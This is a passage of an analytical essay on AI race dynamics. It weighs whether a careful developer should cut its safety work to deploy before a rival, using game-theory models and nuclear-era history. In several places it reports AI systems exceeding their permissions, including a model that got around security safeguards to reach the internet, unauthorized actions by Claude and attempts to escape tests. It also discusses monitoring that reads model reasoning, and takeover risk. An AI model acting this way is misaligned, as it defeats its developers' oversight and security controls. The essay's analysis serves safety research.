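Other estimates are much gloomier. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* considers takeover arguably the most likely outcome even if a responsible company spends its lead of up to twelve months well. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks alignment is probably solvable with enough time but doesn't expect the world to have that time on its present course. His co-author Thomas Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026)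 that the group's plan would spread development over "maybe a decade or so" instead of a single year.

If the pessimists are right, six more months will not make the careful developer's system safe. The rival's system would presumably be at least as dangerous, so this doesn't settle whether to deploy first. But k would be harder to achieve, because a system that its own developer can't control is a poor defence against another.

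These are all personal judgments. They differ enough to change the best choice in the running example, and nobody has the data to choose between them.

### What companies did with extra time in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI spent much of the time they gained by delaying training in 2026 on computer security. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes stronger isolation for programs that models write, new barriers between risky work and the internet, and repeated simulated attacks on those barriers.

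OpenAI also extended its monitoring, which had focused on internal use and the main training runs of its most powerful models. It now requires monitoring whenever a model above a certain level of ability has access to tools during testing or reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Simple detectors continuously check the model's internal activity and pass anything suspicious to more expensive automated investigators. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that this adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

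Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each team had to meet security criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a tool that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test.

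Later in the year, Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, the company moved dozens of technical staff, and then more than 100 others, to safety projects. It set up highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. It has also been replacing outside software with its own, partly with Claude's help, and improving its training data and exercises.

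Some of this work protects against theft. *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that an earlier pause of more than a month had the same purpose. Better security matters in a race because a rival that steals a model no longer has to wait for its own.

Most of these delays came before or during training, so they didn't give developers time to make a finished system safer. One came closer to doing so, when Anthropic postponed full internal use of an advanced model to test it further and strengthen monitoring, according to UA.News' *Anthropic delays AI model training by six weeks*. If Bostrom is right about the windfall, a week of this kind of delay should remove more risk than a week's delay before training starts.

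In describing this work, neither company reported a measured reduction in the risk of catastrophe. Fixing 18,000 security issues almost certainly helped, but how much depends on how serious they were and how many remain. Amodei described the number as typical of what AI-driven searches find across the industry.

The benefit of wider monitoring is also uncertain. Part of OpenAI's system reads the reasoning that models write as they work. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out that this reasoning does not always accurately reflect a model's goals. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said the company knew of this problem and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to hide their intentions.

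Lotz reports that in September, only weeks after OpenAI had described its new barriers, one of its internal models got around security safeguards and gained unauthorized access to the internet. This is discouraging because it shows that the barriers were incomplete, but the work may still have been useful, since the same model might have done more harm without them.

Better tests might not settle the question either. In one version of Bostrom's model, the chance that a system fails a safety test equals its true risk. A system with a 20 percent risk then passes 80 percent of the time, and one with a 10 percent risk passes 90 percent. If the developer initially considers the two risk levels equally likely, it would need to see about six passes in a row before the lower one became twice as likely as the higher. Tests like these can identify a terrible system, but they are nearly useless for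 showing whether months six to twelve have halved the risk.

### Time without a plan

Extra months do little good if the developer doesn't know how to use them. Amodei says this is why he thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers can learn a great deal from current models.

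*What's the short timeline plan?*, an essay by a member of the testing organisation Apollo Research, criticises how few detailed plans for using the time are public. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* offers one for an imaginary developer called Magma, with rough rules for dividing limited resources among its goals as time passes. Without such a plan, a developer may spend the time on whatever safety tests it already knows how to run. Bostrom warns that badly designed regulation could have a similar result, with box-ticking displacing work that would reduce the risk.

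A developer can also make the end of a delay depend on results. Anthropic may extend its six-week postponement if safety work has not gone well enough by January, according to UA.News. Bostrom's model with tests supports this approach, because its best policy has no fixed launch date. The developer launches early if the system keeps passing and later if it keeps failing. A developer that has committed to deploying just before month six can't respond to a failed test in month five.

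So if the developer in the running example has no plan for months six to twelve, it loses little by giving them up. But its estimate of 20 percent at month six may also be too optimistic, because a developer without a plan for the second half of the year may not have had much of a plan for the first half.

### Ways to lose time without losing all of the work

The developer could deploy six months earlier without halving its safety work. It could do all of the work faster, drop only the parts that matter least, or limit who can use the system at first. The table shows what each option might achieve, under assumptions explained below.

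| What the developer does | Risk from its own system | k needed to beat not deploying |
|---|---|---|
| Stops halfway through its plan | 20% | 0.58 |
| Drops the least useful half of the work | 16% | 0.44 |
| Gives selected partners access, then deploys widely at month twelve | 14.5% | 0.40 |
| Fits the whole plan into six months | 10% | 0.26 |

Compressing the whole plan is the best of these options if it can be done. Some safety work goes faster with more staff and computing power. Mint's *The AI researchers pushing computers to launch nightmare scenarios* describes a tester at Anthropic in 2024 who launched a thousand copies of a model at once, each trying to break into a simulated target, and at least one succeeded within minutes. More staff and computing power also speed up the search for security flaws, because many people or AIs can look in different places at the same time.

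Other work has to be done in order. Anthropic's alignment researchers describe a cycle in which they train a model and audit it for signs of misalignment using several methods. If they find any, they try to identify the cause, then rewind the training and try again. A larger team can run more audits at once, but it can't audit the corrected model until that model exists. Outside reviewers also need time to reach their own conclusions, and testers can't find a fault that appears after weeks of use until they have used the model for that long.

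Suppose nine of the twelve planned months are work that extra resources could make three times as fast, and the other three are waiting. The whole plan then takes six months. If more than six months are waiting, no amount of money will fit the plan into six months. New and reassigned staff also need time to learn the work, so if a developer starts hiring and reassigning people only when it hears of the rival, much of the six months may pass before they are useful.

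The developer can also give safety researchers more of the time it has. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic plans to wait 14 days before using it to improve later models. Safety and security work may begin at once, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The wait is short, but it gives safety teams first use of each new model.

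Dropping the least useful work is attractive if some of the planned work is much less useful than the rest. If half of it would provide only a fifth of the 30-point reduction in risk, as assumed in the table, leaving that half out raises the final risk from 10 to 16 percent. But it is hard to know which half that is. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, told Mint that without hard constraints it is easy to do "motivated reasoning" and cut testing a little short to keep up with others. A developer in a hurry will be tempted to decide that its slowest tests are its least useful. A ranking that its researchers made before they knew about the rival would be safer.

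A developer that first releases its model only to selected partners can still do the later safety work. Axios reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have both done this with some models. The table uses an assumed risk of 5 percent for partner access from month six and 10 percent for wide deployment at month twelve, after the developer completes its plan. The combined risk is 14.5 percent. If the narrow release prevented half of the rival's risk, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 0.73, the same as for a full release at month six with k = 0.7.

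Whether a narrow release could prevent that much depends on how k works. A few hundred well-chosen partners might provide most of the benefit if the system is mainly used to repair weaknesses in important networks, but they would provide very little if the developer hopes to take the rival's customers. The risk will also be much higher than 5 percent if the company gives few outsiders access but lets the system run much of the company's research.

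A narrow release also lets the developer learn some lessons that come only from use. Customers try things that testers did not think of, and a system may behave differently over months of real work than in a short test. Bostrom lists losing this experience among the dangers of a long halt, since the world would have less chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them. If the developer would learn little from the remaining laboratory tests, six months of use by selected partners might reduce the risk more than six months of further testing.

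This works best for faults that first appear in small, reversible ways, such as a model that exceeds its permissions and leaves a record of it. It would be a poor way to find out whether a system will try to escape human control once it has the opportunity, because by then the developer may not be able to withdraw it.

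## What it changes to know the rival's date

Suppose first that the rival's date is fixed and the careful developer is sure of it. In the running example, with a prevented share of 0.7, a developer that deploys first after t months of safety work avoids catastrophe with probability

(1 − 0.4 × 2^(−t/6)) × 0.91

where 0.91 is the chance that the rest of the rival's risk does no harm. The result is 0.62 at month two, 0.71 at month five and 0.728 at month six. After that the developer no longer comes first, and the advantage is gone. So the best early deployment comes just before the rival's. A developer that knew only that its rival would deploy "soon" might rush out at month two, when it would do better to withdraw and accept 0.70.

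Deploying just before the rival is difficult. A system that protects computer networks may need a month's head start to prevent 70 percent of the rival's risk. If so, the developer has to deploy at month five, which gives 0.706, almost no better than withdrawing. A small error in the date also matters. If the rival is equally likely to deploy at month five, six or seven, the best fixed plan is still to deploy just before month six, but its advantage over withdrawing falls from 2.8 percentage points to 1.9.

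### When both sides can move

A dismissive rival may still speed up to be first. If it hears that the careful developer will deploy a day before month six, it can move its own deployment to two days before, and the developer can then move to three. Each move gives up one day of preparation to be first, so both dates keep getting earlier, a process economists call unravelling.

Fudenberg and Tirole (1985), in *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology*, worked out how early two firms will adopt the same new technology when each tries to preempt the other. Steg (2016), in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*, gives a clear account of their game. The cost of adopting falls over time, so each firm would like to wait, but the first to adopt earns extra until the second follows. Each firm therefore tries to adopt slightly earlier than the other, until they reach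 the date when the higher cost of adopting early cancels the advantage of being first. One firm adopts then, and the other waits for the date that is most profitable for a follower.

The running example has a stopping point of the same kind. With k at 0.7, a developer that wants only the lowest total risk gains nothing by deploying first before about month 4.8, when its own system still carries a risk of 23 percent. If the rival threatens to deploy earlier than that, the developer should let it go first and stay out. With k at 1, the stopping point is about two and a half months. Undercutting can erase everything the developer hoped to gain by shortening its safety work, but it doesn't give a developer that cares only about total risk a reason to deploy today. A developer that also wants the customers would deploy earlier than these stopping points.

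Fudenberg and Tirole found that the two firms can avoid unravelling and both adopt late, at the same time, if the gain from preempting is small enough. Undercutting is also possible only if firms can change their dates. Steg contrasts their game with an earlier one by the economist Jennifer Reinganum, in which firms commit to dates in advance and keep to them even if the other moves first. A rival that has promised large customers its system on a certain day may be in roughly that position.

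Hopenhayn and Squintani (2011), in *Preemption Games with Private Information*, found that races last longer on average when firms keep their progress secret. They studied two firms whose research advances at random and stays hidden until one of them files a patent. Early on, neither firm has much reason to think the other is about to finish, so each holds out for a valuable invention. As time passes without news, the risk of being preempted grows, and each firm becomes willing to patent something less valuable. When progress is public, the firms almost immediately lower their standard to a level that secretive firms would approach only after a very long time. Bobtcheff and Mariotti (2010), in *Potential Competition in Preemption Games*, found that hidden information also tends to reduce the loss from preemption when a firm doesn't know whether it has a competitor.

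The effect of knowing a date depends on who knows what. If only the careful developer knows the other's date, it can use its full six months without being undercut. If the rival also knows the developer's plan, the unravelling can begin. The developer therefore has a selfish reason to learn its rival's date and hide its own. But secrecy makes agreements harder to reach, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that cannot promptly see that a rival has stopped may hold out against each other.

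### A race between teams that choose their own safety

The best-known model of this problem lets every team choose how careful to be. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine n teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. It chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is

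c − s

and the team with the highest score wins. Precautions slow a team down, so a less able team can win by taking fewer of them.

The winner's system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) explains that a team with an enmity of 0.4 considers another team's victory 40 percent as bad as a disaster. At an enmity of 1 the two are equally bad, and at 0 the team does not mind who wins.

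This model assumes that only the winner's system can cause harm, which in the running example's terms means k is 1. That assumption may make winning look more useful for safety than it is.

Armstrong and colleagues found the Nash equilibrium in three cases, which differ in what the teams know. The last column of the table shows the results of their formulas for two teams with an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 3.

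| What each team knows | Safety in equilibrium (never above 1) | Risk of disaster in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | µ / (en) | 0% |
| Its own capability only | c / (en − e + 1) | 15% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ / e for the leading team | 30% |

Here Δ is the leading team's capability advantage over the second team. To see where the last formula comes from, suppose the leader's capability is 1.3, the second team's is 1.0, and the enmity is 0.5. The advantage is 0.3, so the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 / 0.5 = 0.6 and has a 40 percent chance of causing a disaster.

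If the leader chose a higher safety level, say 0.8, the second team could win with a level just under 0.5. Winning would be worth about 0.5 to the second team, and letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, so it would cut its safety and overtake. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team would have to drop to 0.3 to win, and losing is also worth 0.3, so it would gain nothing by overtaking. The highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken is therefore 0.6. If the leader's advantage shrank to 0.1, that level would fall to 0.2 and the risk of disaster would rise to 80 percent.

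The first formula covers teams with no information, which all behave alike and each win with probability 1/n. A team that cuts safety slightly gains value in proportion to se/µ, because it is more likely to win. It also loses value in proportion to 1/n, the chance that it wins anyway and suffers from its own carelessness. The gain and loss balance when s is µ/(en). In the example this is more than 1, so both teams choose complete safety.

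### Why knowing more can be dangerous

When each team knows only its own capability, a strong team expects to win and can be careful. In the example, a team takes risks only if its capability is below 2. The stronger team wins, so the winner takes risks only if both teams are below 2, which happens 44 percent of the time. The average risk in those cases is one third, so the overall risk is 15 percent.

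When every team's capability is known, being strong is no longer enough to make a team feel secure. Two excellent teams that are nearly level will both cut their precautions, because each can see that a little less safety would decide the race. In the example, this happens whenever the gap between them is less than 1, which is 56 percent of the time, and the average risk in those cases is 53 percent. If capability mattered twice as much (a maximum of 6), the overall risk would fall to about 4 percent with private knowledge but only to 16 percent with public knowledge. The risk is lower with private knowledge because two teams are less likely to both be weak than to be close in capability.

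Armstrong and colleagues note an exception. Public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and haste matters a lot relative to skill. For two teams with an enmity of 0.5 and a maximum capability of 0.5, their formulas give a very high risk either way, at 78 percent with private knowledge and 67 percent with public.

A dismissive rival doesn't fit the model neatly, since all the teams in it dislike disaster. Suppose instead that the second team never takes precautions. The leader then wins only if its safety is below its advantage in capability, so the limit in the first example is 0.3, not 0.6. As in the six-month case, the developer can take only as much care as its lead allows. Knowing the size of the lead doesn't make the rival any less careful here, and it helps the leader, which might otherwise cut safety too much or too little.

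Knowing the rival's date can still do harm by changing how the careful developer itself behaves. If k is 0 and the developer wants the customers, it cuts its safety time when it learns the date, which lowers the chance of no catastrophe from 0.63 to 0.56.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the rule that the highest score always wins. In their version, a team that is ahead by d wins with probability

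1 / (1 + exp(−m × d))

where m measures how decisive a small lead is. If m is 0, the winner is picked by luck. If m is 6, a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 percent of the time, and if m is 50 it wins more than 99 percent of the time. As m grows without limit, the results become those of Armstrong and colleagues.

Emery-Xu and colleagues agree that teams are safest when they know nothing, though they point out that real competitors usually know something about their own abilities. They disagree about public knowledge, which they find more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads decide the race. In the case they plot, with an enmity of 0.9, the change comes at an m of about 6. Teams that learn they are far apart compete less, while teams that learn they are close cut their precautions. When luck plays a large part, cutting precautions helps a team little even in a close race, so the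 main effect of the information is to reduce competition between teams that are far apart.

In the six-month case, both systems exist or nearly exist, so whoever picks the earlier date will almost certainly deploy first. But a one-day lead is worth competing for only if it wins something, such as a contract that goes to one company. If customers or network defenders need months to respond, a small lead matters little, and the more hopeful result from Emery-Xu and colleagues applies.

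They also dropped the assumption that a losing team's system is harmless. The more the loser's precautions affect the final outcome, the more dangerous the race becomes, whatever the teams know, because each team gets only part of the benefit of its own caution and so has less reason to be careful. In most real cases the loser's precautions probably matter substantially, so the simple model looks too optimistic.

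*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that mutual inspection may calm a race while neither side is close to a usable system. But once a lagging side can see that the other is about to deploy, it may launch an unsafe system of its own in self-defence. A six-month warning comes at this late, dangerous stage.

### When the date may slip

Suppose now that the rival may miss its date, so that it will either deploy at month six or slip past month twelve. If the careful developer cuts its safety time, the chance of no catastrophe is 0.728 in either case. If it keeps its schedule and the rival deploys on time, the developer stays out and the chance is 0.70. If it keeps its schedule and the rival slips, the developer deploys first at month twelve, with a system that carries a 10 percent risk, and the chance is 0.9 × 0.91 = 0.819.

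If p is the chance that the rival will be six months late, keeping the schedule gives 0.70 + 0.119p, which is more than 0.728 when p is above about 24 percent. A developer that would cut its safety time if the rival's date were certain should therefore keep its schedule if it thinks that chance is at least one in four.

The threshold depends heavily on k. If k is 0.6, cutting is barely better than withdrawing even without slippage, so a 4 percent chance of slippage is enough to reject it. If k is 1, the chance has to exceed 50 percent.

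The developer does even better if it can delay the choice. Suppose it can tell by month five whether the rival is on schedule. It works on safety until then, deploys just before month six if the rival is on schedule, and otherwise keeps working on safety until month twelve.

| Chance that the rival slips past month twelve | Cut regardless | Keep the schedule regardless | Decide at month five |
|---|---|---|---|
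| 0% | 0.7280 | 0.7000 | 0.7280 |
| 10% | 0.7280 | 0.7119 | 0.7371 |
| 25% | 0.7280 | 0.7298 | 0.7508 |
| 50% | 0.7280 | 0.7595 | 0.7735 |
| 75% | 0.7280 | 0.7893 | 0.7963 |

At a 50 percent chance of slippage, deciding late gives 0.7735, compared with 0.7595 for keeping the schedule regardless. Deciding late gains the most over the better of the two fixed plans when those plans are equally good, and the gain is then about two percentage points. These gains are small, but cutting itself improves on withdrawing by less than three points.

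The evidence at month five has to be reliable. If the chance of slippage is 50 percent and the signs are right 80 percent of the time, deciding late gives only 0.7616. If they are right less than about 76 percent of the time, the developer should ignore them and keep its schedule, because even a sign that the rival is on time would leave too large a chance that the rival is late.

To decide late, the developer must also still be able to prepare an early release at month five. It has to run the most important tests in the first five months and have computing capacity, monitoring and staff for a release available at short notice. Rearranging the work this way may make the full plan less effective, but at a 50 percent chance of slippage it is worth doing as long as it raises the risk at month twelve from 10 percent to no more than about 13 percent.

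A company that has a release ready, with staff and customers waiting for it, may also find reasons to go ahead even if the rival is late. It could reduce this risk by writing down in advance what evidence would count as the rival being on time, and by giving the decision to someone whose bonus does not depend on the launch.

Real delays also vary in length. If the rival slips to month nine and the developer finds out in time, the developer can deploy just before then and get 0.78. If the developer has kept its original schedule, the rival deploys first and the developer is back at 0.70. So a developer that can prepare a release quickly should move its own date back with the rival's, rather than choose only between months six and twelve.

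### How well competitors have known each other's dates

In June 1942, Arthur Compton, who ran the atomic laboratory at the University of Chicago, warned that the Germans might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the American ones would be ready. He had no intelligence about the German programme and assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew and would act on it.

That same month Hitler decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (2022). His armaments chief and the physicists expected a bomb to take three or four years, too long to affect the war, and the country needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Compton had judged the German scientists' ability correctly but misjudged what their government would do with it.

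Germany did start early on the atomic bomb, but that was a poor guide to who would finish. Ord (2022), in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*, notes that the German project had moderate political support from 1939, while the American one spent three years under a badly run committee with little money. Once the United States committed itself, it spent more than a hundred times as much in three years as it had in the previous three.

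Better evidence arrived slowly and changed little. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was not serious, but General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, did not think he could rely on this. In November 1944 the scientist Samuel Goudsmit, on a mission that followed the Allied armies, found documents in Strasbourg that he later called irrefutable evidence that Germany had no atomic weapons. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes him pointing out that this was eight months before the first American test. The project continued, but its target was by then Japan. This is discouraging for a developer that plans to decide late, because news of a rival's failure helps only if the developer is still willing to change course.

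Emery-Xu and colleagues think uncertainty about Germany is part of the reason the United States put speed ahead of safety. The physicist Edward Teller feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. Uncertainty about Germany is a plausible explanation for 1942, but it can't account for the final decision to go ahead with the test in July 1945, since Germany had surrendered two months earlier.

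The scientists of 1942 had good reason to press for a bomb, because a German monopoly would have been appalling. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls them "surely right" to have done so, given what they knew. But Albert Einstein, whose letter to President Roosevelt had helped start the American effort, later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail.

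The United States made a similar mistake about intercontinental missiles, and this time the rival encouraged it. In October 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev announced that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that he hoped to persuade the Americans they were too far behind to compete. The US Air Force privately believed the Soviets had a large lead, and the United States built missiles as fast as it could. One American forecast was that the Soviet Union would have 140 to 200 missiles on launchers by mid-1961.

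That September, American intelligence agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. Their report, *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (U.S. State Department, 1961), notes that Soviet propaganda had "assiduously cultivated an image of great ICBM strength". The head of Air Force intelligence disagreed with the new estimate and put the number at about 50. Estimates in a memorandum written shortly before the revision, also published by the State Department, ranged from "a few" to 125.

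Later accounts often give the Soviet missile total as four. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists attributes this figure to the 1961 estimate, citing the former nuclear planner Daniel Ellsberg, but the estimate's published text gives 10 to 25. The United States had about 40 missiles, so it was ahead on either count, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000.

Khrushchev's bluff seems to have produced the buildup it was meant to prevent, though it was not the only cause. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) blames the impression made by real Soviet successes in rocketry and space flight from the summer of 1957. The agency had an interest in spreading the blame, since its own estimates had contributed to the scare, but its explanation is reasonable. The Soviet Union had shown that it could build a long-range rocket, and many people took this as evidence that it was building hundreds.

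The Soviet Union chose not to deploy its first missile in large numbers. The 1961 estimate suggests that Soviet leaders found it too cumbersome and decided to wait for the next design, which was running late. An AI company could likewise hold back a system, using it only for research while it prepares a better one. So a careful developer also has to find out whether its rival intends to release a system once it can.

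American analysts forecast much better once they had good evidence. In September 1961 they expected 75 to 125 Soviet launchers by the middle of 1963. According to a later estimate published by the U.S. State Department, technical trouble interrupted the Soviet programme and left a somewhat smaller force than analysts had come to expect, with 105 to 120 launchers in operation by October 1963. The 1961 forecast was still close despite these delays.

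Competitors can also deploy earlier than expected, so a developer should not assume that every alarming date is too early. The first Soviet atomic bomb came almost four years sooner than American experts had expected, as Houghton recounts in a dissertation on scientific intelligence, although the same intelligence services had judged the German programme correctly in 1944. Wohlstetter (1974) complained that the missile gap had created a myth that Americans always overestimate their opponents. He argued that they went on to underestimate Soviet missile deployments for far longer than the roughly three years when they had feared a gap.

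Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate their model with the missile race and three other cases. After the Soviet Union publicly launched the first satellite in 1957, the United States hurried to launch its own, failed in a test that December and succeeded early the next year. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race. Most countries that are openly far behind in nuclear weapons don't try to catch up. The cases fit the theory well, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose one for each combination of close or distant rivals and public or private knowledge, so the cases are examples of the theory rather than a test of it.

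AI may be easier to bluff about than missiles. The AI expert Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warns that a country could fake AI advances fairly easily and lead others to spend heavily on copying something unachievable. A company could likewise announce a six-month date to impress investors or discourage a competitor from continuing. Evidence that costs the rival money, such as computing capacity already rented to serve customers, should count for more than the announcement.

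The delays that AI companies reported in 2026, such as Anthropic's six-week postponement of training, mostly lasted weeks. If the rival's deployment slipped by six weeks, a developer that kept its twelve-month schedule would still deploy second. A developer that noticed the delay in time could use the extra six weeks to reduce its own risk from 20 percent to about 17 percent, which would raise the chance of no catastrophe from 0.728 to about 0.755.

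## Why competitors deploy early even when disaster would strike them all

The finance scholar David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a large danger of catastrophe would not slow selfish competitors down, although a catastrophe would hurt the company that caused it along with everyone else. In his model, two competitors who know that a disaster would ruin them both still deploy at exactly the same point as two who don't care about it.

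### How the cost of a disaster cancels out

Tan's game has two players and ends when one of them, the leader, deploys. The leader pays a cost I. With probability π its system is safe, and the leader earns V, the value of the technology, minus a share S that goes to the follower. With probability 1 − π a disaster follows, which costs each player D. The expected payoffs are

Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

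Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines because the disaster harms the follower as much as the leader. It therefore cancels when a player subtracts one line from the other to decide which position it prefers.

Suppose deploying costs 10, the system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and second place earns nothing. If the prize for leading, V, is 30 and the harm each competitor suffers in a disaster, D, is 100, the leader expects 24 − 20 − 10 = −6 and the follower expects −20, so leading is better by 14. If D is 1,000, the leader expects −186 and the follower −200, so leading is still better by 14.

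Two values of V matter in this model. At the preemption threshold, leading becomes as good as following:

I / ((1 − 2S)π)

At the survival threshold, the leader breaks even after allowing for its own share of the possible disaster:

(I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

| Cost of a disaster to each player (D) | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold | Survival minus preemption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5 | 15 | 2.5 |
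| 100 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 1,000 | 12.5 | 262.5 | 250 |

Tan calls the values between the preemption and survival thresholds the "suicide region". In this region, a player would rather lead than follow, even though the leader expects to lose. A worse disaster widens the region because it raises the survival threshold without changing the preemption threshold.

Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, compares the two thresholds directly and finds that the region exists when

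D > IS / ((1 − 2S)(1 − π))

If second place earns nothing, the right-hand side is zero, so any possible disaster that does any harm creates the region. If second place earns 20 percent of the value, D must exceed about 16.7. Tan's version of this condition contains V, which must be a mistake, since neither threshold depends on V. He also subtracts the thresholds in the wrong order when measuring the region's width. Despite these mistakes, his conclusion that the region grows with D still holds.

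In nuclear deterrence, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first survives as long as its enemy doesn't strike either, so the possible disaster counts fully against striking. With the same numbers, a first strike would have to be worth 37.5 when D is 100 and 262.5 when D is 1,000.

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, simplifies the argument for a policy audience. It suggests that Washington and Beijing both know the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. That fear may be real, but the cancellation doesn't depend on it. In the example, a follower whose rival succeeds earns nothing, but isn't conquered or humiliated.

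### When each side thinks it is the safer one

If one player's system is safer than the other's, D comes back into the comparison as a reason to hurry. Leading is then worth an extra D × (own safety − rival's safety), which is the saviour premium described earlier. With no prize for second place, the preemption threshold becomes

(I − D × (own safety − rival's safety)) / own safety

In the running example, the careful developer's rushed system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, and the rival's has a 70 percent chance. If D is 50, the threshold falls from 12.5 to 6.25. If D is 100, it falls to zero, and the developer would accept the full cost of deploying even if the prize were worth nothing. Because its system is safer than the rival's, the more the developer fears a disaster, the stronger its reason to deploy first.

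This is reasonable if the developer is right about the difference in safety. But suppose that both systems in fact have a 75 percent chance of being safe, while each side believes that its own has an 80 percent chance and the other's 70. With accurate beliefs, each side's threshold would be 13.3, whatever the harm from a disaster (D). With these mistaken beliefs and a D of 100, the threshold is zero for both. Each side hurries to protect the world from the other's system, although the two are equally safe, and if hurrying means less testing, both systems become more dangerous.

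For the same reason, Tan expects little from "warning shots", meaning serious but survivable AI disasters. A warning shot that raised everyone's estimate of D from 50 to 100 would lower the threshold in the example from 6.25 to zero. This assumes that people learn only about D. An accident could just as well persuade a developer that its tests miss important faults. If the developer then lowered its estimate of its own safety from 80 to 70 percent, the premium would vanish. Tan also accepts that a severe enough accident might lead governments to change the payoffs.

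He connects the premium with the "unilateralist's curse", which Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). In this problem, several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and all of them want what is best for everyone. Each estimates the action's value with some random, unbiased error and acts if the estimate is positive, so the most optimistic person decides for the whole group. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the action worthwhile. The chance that at least one person takes it is 29 percent with two people, about 50 percent with four and 75 percent with eight.

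Bostrom and colleagues give an example from the race for the atomic bomb. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium could sustain an explosive chain reaction, and he resolved to tell nobody. Other scientists may have done the same. When war broke out, Rotblat changed his mind because he thought Germany was probably working on a bomb. He confided in colleagues, which set off the British bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether he was wrong to speak.

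The curse differs from the saviour premium in that Bostrom and colleagues assume an action has the same value whoever takes it, while the premium depends entirely on who deploys. But in both cases, the most optimistic party is the most likely to act. If several developers have equally safe systems, the one that most overestimates the safety of its own is the most likely to rush.

Their remedy is for each person to assume that their own estimate of the value of acting is the highest in the group, because their decision changes the outcome only when nobody else would act. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if they estimate that value at more than 0.54, and four people only if they estimate it at more than 1. A careful developer could apply this by asking why other careful companies, facing the same rival, have kept to their schedules.

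The curse also applies when any one member of a group can spoil something that needs all of them. Suppose four well-meaning companies agree on a worthwhile pause, and each has a 16 percent chance of wrongly concluding that it is a mistake. The pause will break down about half the time.

### What the comparison leaves out

Tan compares leading with following at a single moment. But the careful developer's rival can't deploy until month six, so the developer isn't choosing between leading and following today.

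In the running example, the developer's system has a 60 percent chance of being safe today and an 80 percent chance just before month six. Let V and D both be 100 and the cost 10. Deploying today is worth 60 − 40 − 10 = 10, while following a rival that deployed an equally unsafe system today would be worth −40, so Tan's comparison favours deploying. But deploying just before month six is worth 80 − 20 − 10 = 50. The gain from waiting is 0.2 × (V + D), which is 40 here and would be 220 if D were 1,000. D does not cancel out of this comparison, so a larger D gives the developer more reason to use its whole lead.

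The comparison also omits the possibility that nobody deploys. When V is 30 and D is 100, the leader expects −6, but each player gets zero if both hold back. A player confident that the other will hold back should therefore do the same. Tan's players race only if they expect somebody to deploy eventually, perhaps because the technology will keep gaining value until it passes the survival threshold. They then deploy as early as the preemption threshold, because of the unravelling that Fudenberg and Tirole described. A dismissive rival will deploy anyway, so this gap matters less to the careful developer than the one about timing.

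Another assumption is that the first deployment settles everything, meaning that the prevented share k is 1. If k is 0, the rival deploys as well, and the chance of a disaster is 44 percent if the careful developer rushes and 30 percent if it stays out. Even if the careful developer kept the whole prize, rushing would be the better choice only if V were above 43 when D is 100, and above 268 when D is 1,000, so a worse disaster again deters it from rushing.

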